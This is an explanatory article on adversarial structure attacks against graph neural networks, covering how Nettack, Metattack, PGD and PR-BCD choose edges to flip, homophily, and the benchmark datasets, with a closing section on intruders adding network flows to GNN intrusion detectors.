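# Defending graph neural networks against changed edges by ensembling them with an MLP

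## What are graph neural networks and structure attacks?

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about items from the features of each item and the links between items. For instance, it can predict a research paper's topic from the words in its abstract and from the papers it cites or is cited by. In a structure attack, someone adds or removes a few links to change the GNN's predictions, without altering the items themselves. Many defences give some links less weight or delete them, and they lose accuracy on graphs that nobody has attacked. *β-GNN* (Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the GNN's output with that of a plain neural network that takes no links as input.

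Engineers use GNNs to detect intrusions in computer networks, schedule workloads and place components on chips. A few changed links could cause a GNN to miss an intrusion or assign a job to the wrong machine.

### A graph of five papers

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. For example, the nodes could be five research papers, with an edge between two papers when one cites the other. Papers 1, 2 and 3 are about databases, and papers 4 and 5 are about neural networks. The edges are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, so the database papers form a triangle, and paper 4 connects paper 3 to paper 5.

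Each node also has a feature vector. Here it has two entries, which record whether the words "query" and "neuron" occur in the abstract. Papers 1 and 2 have the vector (1, 0), papers 4 and 5 have (0, 1), and paper 3, which describes a database of brain recordings, has (1, 1). The five vectors are the rows of the feature matrix *X*. The adjacency matrix *A* has a 1 in row *u* and column *v* if an edge joins *u* and *v*, and a 0 if not. Row 3 is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), because paper 3 has edges to papers 1, 2 and 4.

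Node classification is the task of predicting the class of every node when only some nodes have labels. If a librarian has labelled papers 1 and 5, the model has to predict the topics of the other three.

### One layer, with and without the edges

The standard GNN for this task is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

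$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I.$$

The matrix *H*⁽ˡ⁾ holds one vector per node, and in the first layer it is *X*. Adding the identity matrix *I* to *A* gives every node an edge to itself, so its own features stay in the calculation. The diagonal matrix *D̃* holds each node's edge count, including the self-edge. Multiplying by the normalised adjacency matrix replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, where the weight between nodes *u* and *v* is one over the square root of the product of their edge counts. The learned matrix *W*⁽ˡ⁾, shared by all nodes, then mixes the features in each vector, and σ is a nonlinearity, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.

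For paper 3, the weights are 0.25 on itself and 0.29 on each of its three neighbours, and the weighted sum is (0.83, 0.54). Suppose *W* is the identity matrix, so the first number is the score for "databases" and the second is the score for "neural networks". The layer then correctly classifies paper 3 as "databases". The margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, is 0.83 − 0.54 = 0.29. A negative margin means an error.

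Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, turned the final scores into probabilities, and trained the weights to reduce the prediction error on the labelled nodes. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away. Other GNNs keep this scheme but compute the sum differently. The graph attention network (GAT) learns a weight for each neighbour, and GPRGNN, which borrows from the PageRank algorithm, learns a weight for the information from each distance.

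A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is the same computation without the adjacency matrix:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each node's prediction now depends only on its own features. Paper 3 keeps its vector (1, 1), and with the same *W* the two classes tie. A GNN also differs from an MLP that takes the neighbours' features as well, concatenated into one long vector. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) notes that a GNN gives the same result whatever the order of the neighbours, and that one trained GNN works on graphs of any size.

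Kipf and Welling compared a GCN with an MLP, which does not use the edges. With 20 labelled papers per class, the GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly on the citation graph Cora and the MLP 55.1%. On Pubmed, another citation graph, the figures were 79.0% and 71.4%. The MLP was therefore 26 points less accurate on Cora and fewer than 8 points less accurate on Pubmed. A structure perturbation is a set of edges that an attacker or a fault adds to or removes from the graph, while features and labels stay the same. It cannot affect the MLP, because the MLP uses no edges in training or prediction.

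### Homophily and the four test graphs

Summing over neighbours helps paper 3 because most of its neighbours share its topic. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and heterophily the tendency to join nodes of different classes. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, measure it with the edge homophily ratio

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges that join two nodes of the same class}}{\text{number of all edges}}.$$

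In the five-paper graph, only edge 3–4 joins papers on different topics, so *h* = 4/5 = 0.8. Zhu and colleagues also built synthetic graphs with chosen values of *h*. At *h* = 0.7, a GCN reached 84.5% accuracy and an MLP 71.7%. At *h* = 0.1, the GCN fell to 37.1%, while the MLP reached 74.9%. A GCN can therefore do much worse than an MLP even on an unattacked graph if most edges join nodes of different classes.

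Aslan and colleagues tested their ensemble on two homophilous and two heterophilous graphs. The same statistics appear in *GARNET* (2022), which describes an earlier defence.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 | 0.80 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 500 | 0.80 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 62,792 | 5 | 2,325 | 0.23 |
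| Squirrel | 5,201 | 396,846 | 5 | 2,089 | 0.22 |

Cora and Pubmed are larger versions of the five-paper example. According to *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a Cora feature is 1 if a given word occurs in the abstract, and a Pubmed feature weights a word by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. The full Cora has 2,708 papers. The 2,485 in the table form its largest connected part, which most work on robustness uses.

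In Chameleon and Squirrel the nodes are articles from the English Wikipedia and the edges are links between them. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, trace both graphs to their origin: the features record which nouns an article contains, and the class is one of five bands of monthly traffic. (Aslan and colleagues list traffic among the features, which appears to be a slip, since it would give the answer away.)

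The edge counts for Chameleon and Squirrel seem to include each link twice, once per direction, since *p-Laplacian Based Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists 31,371 edges for Chameleon and 198,353 for Squirrel, almost exactly half as many. This matters when an attack is stated as a percentage of edges. The homophily ratio also depends on the number of classes, as Platonov and colleagues point out. With five classes of equal size, random edges would give a ratio of 0.20, so ratios of 0.23 and 0.22 mean that the edges are close to uninformative about whether two articles share a class, not that articles from different classes are especially likely to be linked.

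The more serious problem is that many nodes are duplicates, with the same traffic and neighbours as another node. Platonov and colleagues found 1,387 duplicates among Chameleon's 2,277 nodes and 2,978 among Squirrel's 5,201. When one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can find the answer by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46.2% of its other nodes. Changing edges in these graphs may therefore lower a model's accuracy partly by making duplicates harder to match. Researchers still report results on the original versions. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses them in its main comparison, and also reports that a GCN's accuracy is 35.6% on Chameleon and 34.8% on Squirrel with duplicates removed.

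### The attacker's problem

An attacker who may change edges wants to make the model's loss, a measure of its error, as large as possible without changing too much. In symbols,

$$\max_{E'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(E', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\Delta E| \le b.$$

Here *E′* is the changed set of edges, *f* is the GNN with parameters θ, and *y* holds the true classes. Δ*E* contains every edge the attacker added or removed, and *b* is the perturbation budget. Experimenters state the budget either as a number of edges per attacked node or as a share of all edges, such as 20% of Cora's edges, which is about 1,000.

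On the five-paper graph, a budget of two is enough to change how the GCN layer classifies paper 3. Removing the edge 1–3 and adding the edge 3–5 swaps the paper's scores to (0.54, 0.83), so the layer now classifies it as a neural networks paper. Adding 3–5 alone makes the two scores equal.

The search is hard on a real graph. Cora has about 3 million pairs of nodes whose edge an attacker could flip, and nearly 5 trillion ways to flip two. The attacker also can't follow a gradient in small steps, because an edge is either present or absent. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, got around this with an attack now known as Metattack. It treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous, calculates how the loss *after training* would respond to each entry, flips the pair with the largest estimated effect, and repeats until the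 budget runs out. To stay hard to notice, it also avoids changes that would isolate a node or visibly shift the distribution of edge counts.

In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph and the attacker changes the graph afterwards, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The example above is an evasion attack because *W* did not change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so θ depends on *E′* and the attacker must anticipate what the model will learn. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that poisoning is the natural case for node classification because the unlabelled nodes and their edges are already part of the training graph, so changing them also changes the training data.

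Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran the same attacks as both evasion and poisoning. They attacked nodes that a GCN on Cora had classified correctly, changing at most one edge per node. Nettack, the attack from the 2018 paper, caused errors on 29.6% of these nodes by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. Most of the other attacks also did slightly more damage by poisoning. Aslan and colleagues study only poisoning.

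A targeted attack, such as Nettack, tries to change the predictions for chosen nodes, while an untargeted attack, such as Metattack, tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. One list in *β-GNN* swaps the two terms. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which change the target's own edges or features, and influencer attacks, which work through other nodes. For example, a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to alter the prediction for an account they don't control.

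Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the customary terms. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, so they train a substitute model. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but may be able to query the model and observe its outputs. Nettack and Metattack are gray-box attacks, and both use a simplified two-layer GCN as the substitute. When the resulting changes to the graph are used against a different model, the attack is called a transfer attack. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence.

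### Two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly when nobody has changed the graph. Adversarial accuracy is the same share after an attack within a stated budget. Suppose classifier A scores 85% clean and 55% under attack, and classifier B scores 75% and 70%. If attacks of this strength are present a fraction *p* of the time, A averages 85 − 30*p* and B averages 75 − 5*p*, so B has the higher average accuracy only when *p* exceeds 0.4.

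Real defences involve the same choice. In the experiments of *GARNET*, an undefended GCN on Cora had an accuracy of 81.0% on the clean graph and 55.7% after Nettack had changed five edges per target. A defence that rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its dominant patterns scored 72.7% and 60.3%. By the same arithmetic, the defence has the higher average accuracy only if the graph is under such an attack more than about 64% of the time. An MLP is the extreme case, because changing edges doesn't affect its accuracy, but on Cora that accuracy is low. It can still be more accurate than an attacked GNN, since Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack could push GNNs below a baseline that ignores the edges.

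For targeted attacks, Aslan and colleagues compute both clean and adversarial accuracy on only the target nodes, not the whole graph. *GARNET* reports a clean accuracy on Chameleon of 71.5% in its Nettack experiment and 61.4% in its Metattack experiment for the same undefended GPRGNN, presumably because the test nodes differ. Adversarial accuracy also depends on the attack used. A stronger attack within the same budget could lower it, so the measured figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

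## Why can a few edges change a prediction?

A GNN's prediction for a node depends on the node's neighbours, and an attacker who adds edges chooses some of those neighbours. Nodes with few edges are the easiest targets because each new neighbour makes up a large share of all their neighbours. Several algorithms search for the most damaging edges, and they mostly pick edges that connect nodes of different classes.

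### Averaging over neighbours

Consider a task with two classes, in which every node has a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. One layer of the model replaces each node's score with the mean of its own score and its neighbours' scores. (A GCN uses a weighted sum instead, but the effect is similar.) Suppose a node and its *d* neighbours all score +1, and an attacker connects the node to *k* other nodes that all score −1. The node's new score is

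$$\frac{(d+1)-k}{(d+1)+k}.$$

The score is negative when *k* > *d* + 1, that is, when the inserted neighbours outnumber the node and its original neighbours together. If the node has two neighbours and the attacker inserts four edges, the score is (3 − 4)/7 = −1/7, and the prediction changes. If the node has 20 neighbours, the same four edges give a score of (21 − 4)/25 = 0.68, and the prediction stays the same. The attacker would need 22 edges to change it.

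A node's degree is its number of edges. The average degree is about 4 on Cora and 4.5 on Pubmed, but 28 on Chameleon and 76 on Squirrel, counting each link once. By the formula above, a node of average degree would need 6 inserted edges on Cora and 78 on Squirrel.

Real attacks often need fewer edges, because the scores of a node's neighbours rarely all have the same sign. If one of a node's four neighbours already scores −1, the attacker needs four edges instead of six. If the attacker can also connect the node to others that score −2, two edges are enough. This helps explain how a single changed edge could make a GCN misclassify about a third of the Cora nodes that Ngo and colleagues attacked.

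In a GCN, the degree of the inserted neighbour matters too, because the weight between two nodes falls as their edge counts rise. If each neighbour of the earlier two-neighbour node has four edges, an attacker needs three insertions when the newly connected nodes had one edge each before, and six when they had 20. This calculation covers only one layer. In a second layer, a well-connected node also passes on what it collected from its own neighbours, which can offset its lower weight.

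Zügner and colleagues measured how Nettack's success depends on the target's degree. Among targets with one to five edges, the share that the model classified correctly fell from 87.8% to 0.3%. Among targets with more than 100 edges, it fell from 100% to 5%. A high degree offered little protection in this experiment, where the attacker's budget was the target's degree plus two. In the averaging example, that budget is just enough to change the answer at any degree. With a fixed budget, such as the five edges per target in *GARNET*'s experiments, high-degree nodes should be much safer.

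### What a second layer adds

With two layers, an attacker can affect a node without changing its edges. Suppose the target has two neighbours, each of which has one further neighbour, and all of these nodes score +1. The attacker connects four nodes that score −1 to one of the target's neighbours. After the first layer, that neighbour's score is −1/7, while the target and its other neighbour still score 1. The second layer averages these three scores, so the target's score falls from 1 to (1 + 1 − 1/7)/3, or about 0.62.

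Four edges do much more damage if the attacker connects them to the target itself. Suppose each of the four inserted nodes has two neighbours of its own that also score −1. After the first layer, the target scores −1/7, its two original neighbours score 1, and each inserted node scores −0.5. The mean of these seven numbers is −0.02, so the prediction changes. An attacker who adds edges to only one of the two neighbours can never change the prediction in this example, because the target's score stays above 1/3 however many nodes they attach.

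Zügner and colleagues found a similar gap between direct and influencer attacks. They used Cora-ML, a 2,810-paper citation graph related to Cora, and chose targets that their substitute model had classified correctly. A GCN trained on the clean graph classified 90% of the targets correctly. This fell to 1% when Nettack attacked the targets directly, and to 67% when it attacked through five randomly chosen neighbours of each target.

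The second layer also lets one edge affect many nodes. A new edge changes the first-layer vectors of the two nodes it joins, and the second layer passes these changes to all their neighbours. One edge between two nodes of average degree can therefore affect about 10 predictions on Cora and about 150 on Squirrel, although the effect on each prediction is smaller on Squirrel. An untargeted attacker can use this to affect more predictions with a limited number of edge changes.

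### Why attackers connect unlike nodes

In the averaging example, deleting an edge to a neighbour that scores +1 lowers the sum by one, as much as inserting an edge to a node that scores −1. But a node with two neighbours has only two edges to delete, and its own score of +1 remains after they are gone, so deletions alone can't change the prediction. Insertions aren't limited in this way, because the attacker can connect the target to any of the thousands of other nodes in a graph like Cora and can pick the most harmful ones.

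An inserted neighbour lowers the score only if it differs from the target, so attacks on a homophilous graph tend to add edges between nodes of different classes. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this claim for a two-layer GNN without the nonlinearity and an attacker who changes one edge after training. The theorem assumes that each node's features are a class signal plus a constant background. It also assumes that every node has the same share of neighbours from its own class, with its other neighbours spread evenly over the remaining classes.

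Under these assumptions, a change on a homophilous graph raises the loss for the target only if it increases heterophily. It must connect the target to a node of another class or disconnect it from a node of its own class. Many changes that increase heterophily still do no harm. According to the theorem, changes to the target's own edges do more damage than changes further away.

Zhu and colleagues then checked which edges Nettack picks on real graphs when it is limited to one edge change per target. They counted only targets that a GCN had classified correctly on the clean graph.

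| Graph | Homophily | Attacks | Insertions | Joins different classes, by true label | Joins different classes, by GCN's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.80 | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 0.53 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 0.13 | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

The single deletion on Cora removed an edge between papers of the same class, which also increases heterophily. Citeseer is another citation graph, FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes, and Snap is a sample of patents and their citations with five classes. On FB100 and Snap, many of the inserted edges joined nodes of the same class that the GCN had classified differently, so the new neighbour's predicted class mattered rather than its real one. This is not very surprising, because Nettack's substitute model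 is a simplified GCN, and an edge that lowers a GCN's margin will usually lead to a node that a GCN places in another class.

Under the theory, harmful edges can instead join nodes of the same class when the graph is strongly heterophilous. Most of a node's neighbours in such a graph belong to other classes, so a well-connected node of the target's own class mainly passes on the features of other classes. The edge is harmful only if both nodes have a high enough degree. For instance, with five classes and a target with ten neighbours, the new neighbour must have at least seven neighbours of its own. The homophily ratio must also be lower than random edges would give, which is 0.20 for five classes. Researchers usually call Chameleon and Squirrel heterophilous, but their ratios are slightly above 0.20, so this part of the theory doesn't apply to them.

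On FB100 and Snap, Nettack connected its targets to nodes with few edges. Almost all of these nodes had a degree of one or two, and none had a degree above five.

Nodes with different labels usually have different features as well. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how similar two papers' features are with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that occur in both abstracts divided by the number that occur in at least one. In one example, Nettack attacked node 200 in Cora-ML, a paper with three edges. It removed the edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with node 200. Wu and colleagues also compared a larger set of papers before and after a different attack, and again found many more neighbours with low similarity afterwards. Some defences therefore delete edges between dissimilar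 nodes.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the inserted edges caused the error. After an attack on another paper, a GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the model learn a weight for every edge during training, it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The model had learned low weights for most of the edges between papers with little in common. This was a single paper, chosen because the model had been especially confident about it, but the result fits the averaging example, since the model classified the paper correctly once the new neighbours counted for less.

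### Changed edges and changed features

Attackers may also be able to change features, for example by editing the words in an abstract, but changing an edge usually does more damage. Wu and colleagues explain that adding a neighbour adds its whole feature vector to the sum, while changing one word affects only one entry, and the other neighbours' features can easily mask that change. In their experiments, changing only features generally failed to change the predicted class. Nettack could have changed features in its attack on node 200, but it changed only edges.

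Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack did more damage to its substitute model by changing edges than by changing features. Changing both worked best, and only about three changes were needed to cause an error. But in untargeted attacks, letting the attacker change features as well as edges didn't help. When changes were limited to 10% of the number of edges in Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann raised a GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 38.6% by changing only edges and to 37.2% by changing both. An attacker with more options should do at least as well, so the small shortfall probably comes from the search method, which makes one change at a time and can't undo any.

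Both comparisons treat changing a word and changing an edge as equally difficult, but in an application one may be much easier than the other. Feature changes also affect an MLP more than these results suggest, because an MLP doesn't use information from neighbouring nodes, which could mask the changes.

### Nettack: testing one edge at a time

Nettack searches for harmful edges on its substitute model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between the layers. The scores of this substitute are *Â*²*XW*, where *Â* is the normalised adjacency matrix and *W* is a single learned weight matrix. For a target node *v* whose current class is *c*₀, Nettack tries to maximise

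$$\max_{c \neq c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c} \;-\; [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v,c_0}.$$

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the substitute misclassifies the target. Nettack trains *W* on the clean graph and keeps it fixed. For each edge that the attacker may add or remove, it calculates the value of the expression after that change, and it makes the change that gives the highest value. It repeats this until the budget runs out. The real model is then trained on the changed graph.

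Removing the nonlinearity makes the search fast. The target's scores depend on only one row of *Â*², and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time when an edge changes. Nettack can therefore calculate the exact effect of each candidate change on the substitute. A gradient would only estimate this effect, often poorly, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while adding or removing an edge switches its value between 0 and 1. Zügner and colleagues found cases where the gradient had the wrong sign.

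Wu and colleagues reduced this problem with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient at several points between 0 and 1. In their test, a GCN classified one of 40 Cora-ML nodes correctly after Nettack and none after their attack, a difference too small to rank the two attacks.

Nettack also did considerable damage on Cora-ML when the attacker could see only the 10% of the graph closest to the target, as long as they could change the target's own edges. For an influencer attack, they needed to see about 75% of the graph. The attack's changes also harmed other kinds of model, though to different degrees. A GCN classified 1% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 6% on a graph of political blogs, while a Column Network, a GNN with a different design, classified 17% and 47% correctly. According to Jin and colleagues, Nettack is too slow for large graphs.

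### Metattack: changing what the model learns

To poison a graph, Metattack has to estimate what the model will learn from it, which it does by treating training as one long calculation. If the substitute model trains by gradient descent with learning rate α, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

The adjacency matrix *A* appears in every step, so the final parameters θ after *T* steps are a function of *A*. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the graph is

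$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = \nabla_f \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} \cdot \big[\,\nabla_A f_{\theta_T}(A) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_T}(A)\cdot\nabla_A\theta_T\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the parameters stay fixed, as in the averaging example. The second is the effect of the edge on the parameters, which Zügner and Günnemann calculated by working backwards through 100 training steps. If a pair of nodes already has an edge, Metattack reverses the sign of the gradient before ranking the candidates, because that edge can only be deleted.

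The attacker doesn't know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes. The strongest version of the attack, Meta-Self, therefore trains a model on the labelled nodes, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true classes, and tries to maximise the error on those nodes.

The second term is essential. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% under Meta-Self, but only to 17.2% when the attack omitted the second term. Zügner and Günnemann also trained a GCN on one graph and tested it on the other, with 25% of the edges changed in the attacked graph. A GCN trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 83% on the attacked graph and 85% on the clean one, while a GCN trained on the attacked graph had an accuracy of only 52% even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore lowers accuracy mainly by making the model learn bad parameters, not by giving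 individual nodes misleading neighbours at prediction time.

Zhu and colleagues found similar results. When they used Metattack for evasion, with a budget of 20% of the edges, most models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. When they used it for poisoning with the same budget, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83.1% to 32.0%. Metattack optimises its changes for a model that will train on them, so these results don't show that untargeted evasion is harmless in general.

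The table gives their poisoning results for three common GNNs and an MLP. For Nettack, each target's budget equaled its degree, and the table shows accuracy on the targets. Unlike Zügner and colleagues, they chose the targets at random, so the models misclassified some of them even before the attack.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, Nettack | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, Nettack | Cora, clean (all test nodes) | Cora, Metattack (20%) |
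|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 85.0% | 5.6% | 83.1% | 32.0% |
| GAT | 84.4% | 13.9% | 83.3% | 7.2% | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| GPRGNN | 82.2% | 21.7% | 85.6% | 13.9% | 81.8% | 48.3% |
| MLP | 64.4% | 64.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% |

All three GNNs were less accurate than the MLP under both attacks. The learned weights of GAT and GPRGNN gave little protection against Nettack.

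### Chosen edges and random edges

A graph can also contain wrong edges by accident, for example because of faulty records, but these do much less damage than an attacker's edges. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a baseline that connects each target to randomly selected nodes of other classes. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly after training on the changed graph.

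| Changes to the graph | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Edges chosen by gradient | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |

PolBlogs, the graph of political blogs, has two classes and no features. On the other two graphs, Nettack could change features as well as edges, which gave it an advantage over the random baseline. The gap was smaller but still large for DeepWalk, which ignores features, so Nettack changed only edges. On Cora-ML, DeepWalk classified 46% of the targets correctly after random insertions and 2% after Nettack.

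The number of classes explains part of the gap. To change a prediction, the attacker has to raise the score of one wrong class above that of the true class. Nettack can choose all of the attacked node's new neighbours from the same wrong class. Random neighbours on Cora-ML are spread over six wrong classes, so each class gains only a little. PolBlogs has only one wrong class, so every random edge to another class favours it. This may be why random edges did more damage there than on the citation graphs.

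For untargeted attacks, Zügner and Günnemann used a baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"). It uses the true class of every node to remove random edges within classes and insert random edges between them. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, DICE raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%. With 10% changed, the error rate was 19.5% under DICE and 34.5% under Meta-Self.

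The gap was smaller on Pubmed, where the experiments used an approximation of Metattack that needs less computation. With 5% of the edges changed, the error rate rose from 13.8% to 15.3% under DICE and to 16.4% under the approximation. A defence that withstands the approximation on Pubmed has therefore withstood not much more than label-aware noise.

Truly random noise would probably do less damage than either baseline, because both use the true classes to pick harmful changes. The difference may be small for insertions on Cora-ML, though, because if its seven classes were equal in size, about six in seven random pairs of nodes would belong to different classes anyway.

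Heterophily can't be the whole explanation for Metattack's success. Of the changes that Meta-Self made on Cora-ML, 71.4% were insertions between classes and 15.3% were deletions within a class. The remaining 13% increased homophily. DICE makes only changes of the first two kinds but does far less damage. Zügner and Günnemann looked for other patterns and found that the inserted edges tended slightly to join low-degree nodes and to join nodes that were far apart in the graph. Neither tendency was strong enough to distinguish these edges from ordinary ones, and Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes the inserted edges so harmful.

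### Projected gradient descent and larger graphs

Nettack and Metattack make one change at a time and never undo it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues applied to graphs in 2019, adjusts all possible changes together. It gives every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped. Flipping a pair adds an edge if there is none and removes the edge if there is one. During the search, the model treats these probabilities as fractional edges, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss in small steps.

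If the probabilities add up to more than the budget after a step, the projection adjusts them as little as possible to bring the total back within it. For example, if the budget is two edges and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, they add up to 2.8. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 2. At the end, the attacker draws several sets of edges at random according to the probabilities and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

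PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that an attack on Pubmed, which has fewer than 20,000 nodes, takes about 20 GB. Its method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on only a random block of pairs at a time. After each step, it keeps the pairs whose probability is above zero and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half the block is above zero, it also replaces the pairs with the lowest probabilities, so that at least half the block is new. After a set number of steps, it stops replacing pairs and only refines the probabilities of those that remain.

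PR-BCD needs extra memory beyond what the model uses, and the amount depends on the size of the block, not the size of the graph. On small graphs, PR-BCD reduced accuracy about as much as PGD did. Geisler and colleagues used it to attack all the nodes in a graph of 2.5 million, and single nodes in a graph of 111 million.

Geisler and colleagues also found that many untargeted attacks were weak because they maximised the wrong quantity. Attacks usually maximise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. Cross-entropy keeps rising when the attacker makes an existing error worse, even though this doesn't reduce accuracy any further. They replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin, which changes fastest for nodes close to the boundary between two classes. The table shows how much each quantity rises per unit of lost margin in a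 two-class task.

| Margin before the change | Cross-entropy | Tanh of the negative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clearly correct) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 (already wrong) | 0.88 | 0.07 |

With cross-entropy, the attacker gains most by targeting nodes the model already misclassifies, whereas the replacement loss favors targeting nodes near the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues report that better losses can double the strength of an attack, so an older evaluation that used cross-entropy may have overstated a model's robustness.

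PGD and PR-BCD are white-box attacks in their basic form because they need the gradient of the real model. Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD only for evasion. The later paper *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes Meta-PGD, which combines PGD's gradual search with Metattack's gradients through training, and applies the same idea to PR-BCD so that poisoning attacks work on larger graphs. It also studies attackers who use poisoning and evasion together. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) uses PGD, PR-BCD and a greedy version of PR-BCD to test models that learn partly without labels.

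These attacks follow the gradient of whatever model they are given, so researchers can also aim them at a specific defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used PR-BCD in this way on a citation graph with 169,000 nodes and about 14 billion pairs of nodes. The search used blocks of one million pairs and replaced pairs for 200 steps, so it examined at most about 1.4% of all the pairs in the graph.

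Researchers have also applied the older attack methods to new tasks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) computes gradients through the training process to attack models that predict missing edges instead of classes. Nettack is still a standard test for node classification. Ngo and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark, eight years after its publication.

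## Who can change the graph in anomaly detection and scheduling?

In an intrusion detector or a scheduler, edges come from events and declarations, such as a computer contacting another computer, a program opening a file, or a user submitting a job. An outsider who can cause such events can add edges, often with little effort, but can rarely delete the edges that other people's activity created. Faults often remove edges instead, as when a sensor fails or a record gets lost. In experiments on network traffic, added connections hid most of an intruder's activity from a GNN. There is less evidence on schedulers, and most of it concerns scheduling rules that don't use a neural network.

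### Network traffic

A network intrusion detection system looks for malicious traffic, usually in flow records. Each record summarises one exchange between two endpoints, including its duration and its byte and packet counts. An endpoint is a network address and a port number. In a flow graph, the endpoints are the nodes and the flows are the edges, so the GNN classifies edges as benign or malicious. Other detectors use a line graph, in which every flow is a node and an edge joins two flows that share an endpoint. The task is then node classification, as on Cora. For example, if one endpoint sends flows to three others, the flow graph has four nodes and three edges, and the line graph is a triangle.

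Everyone who uses the network creates edges. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) identifies which edges an intruder can change. It assumes the intruder already controls at least one machine inside a company's network and wants to hide malicious traffic. The intruder can add flows from that machine to any other, and can add nodes by contacting endpoints that aren't yet in the graph. Each addition takes little effort, because even a very short exchange produces a flow record.

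Deleting a flow is much harder. The intruder would need access to the software that collects the records or builds the graph, which is usually among the best protected parts of a network. Adding a flow between two machines the intruder doesn't control would require a forged sender address, and many networks block those. In practice, every added flow starts at a machine the intruder controls. The malicious flows also stay in the graph, because the intruder still needs them for the attack.

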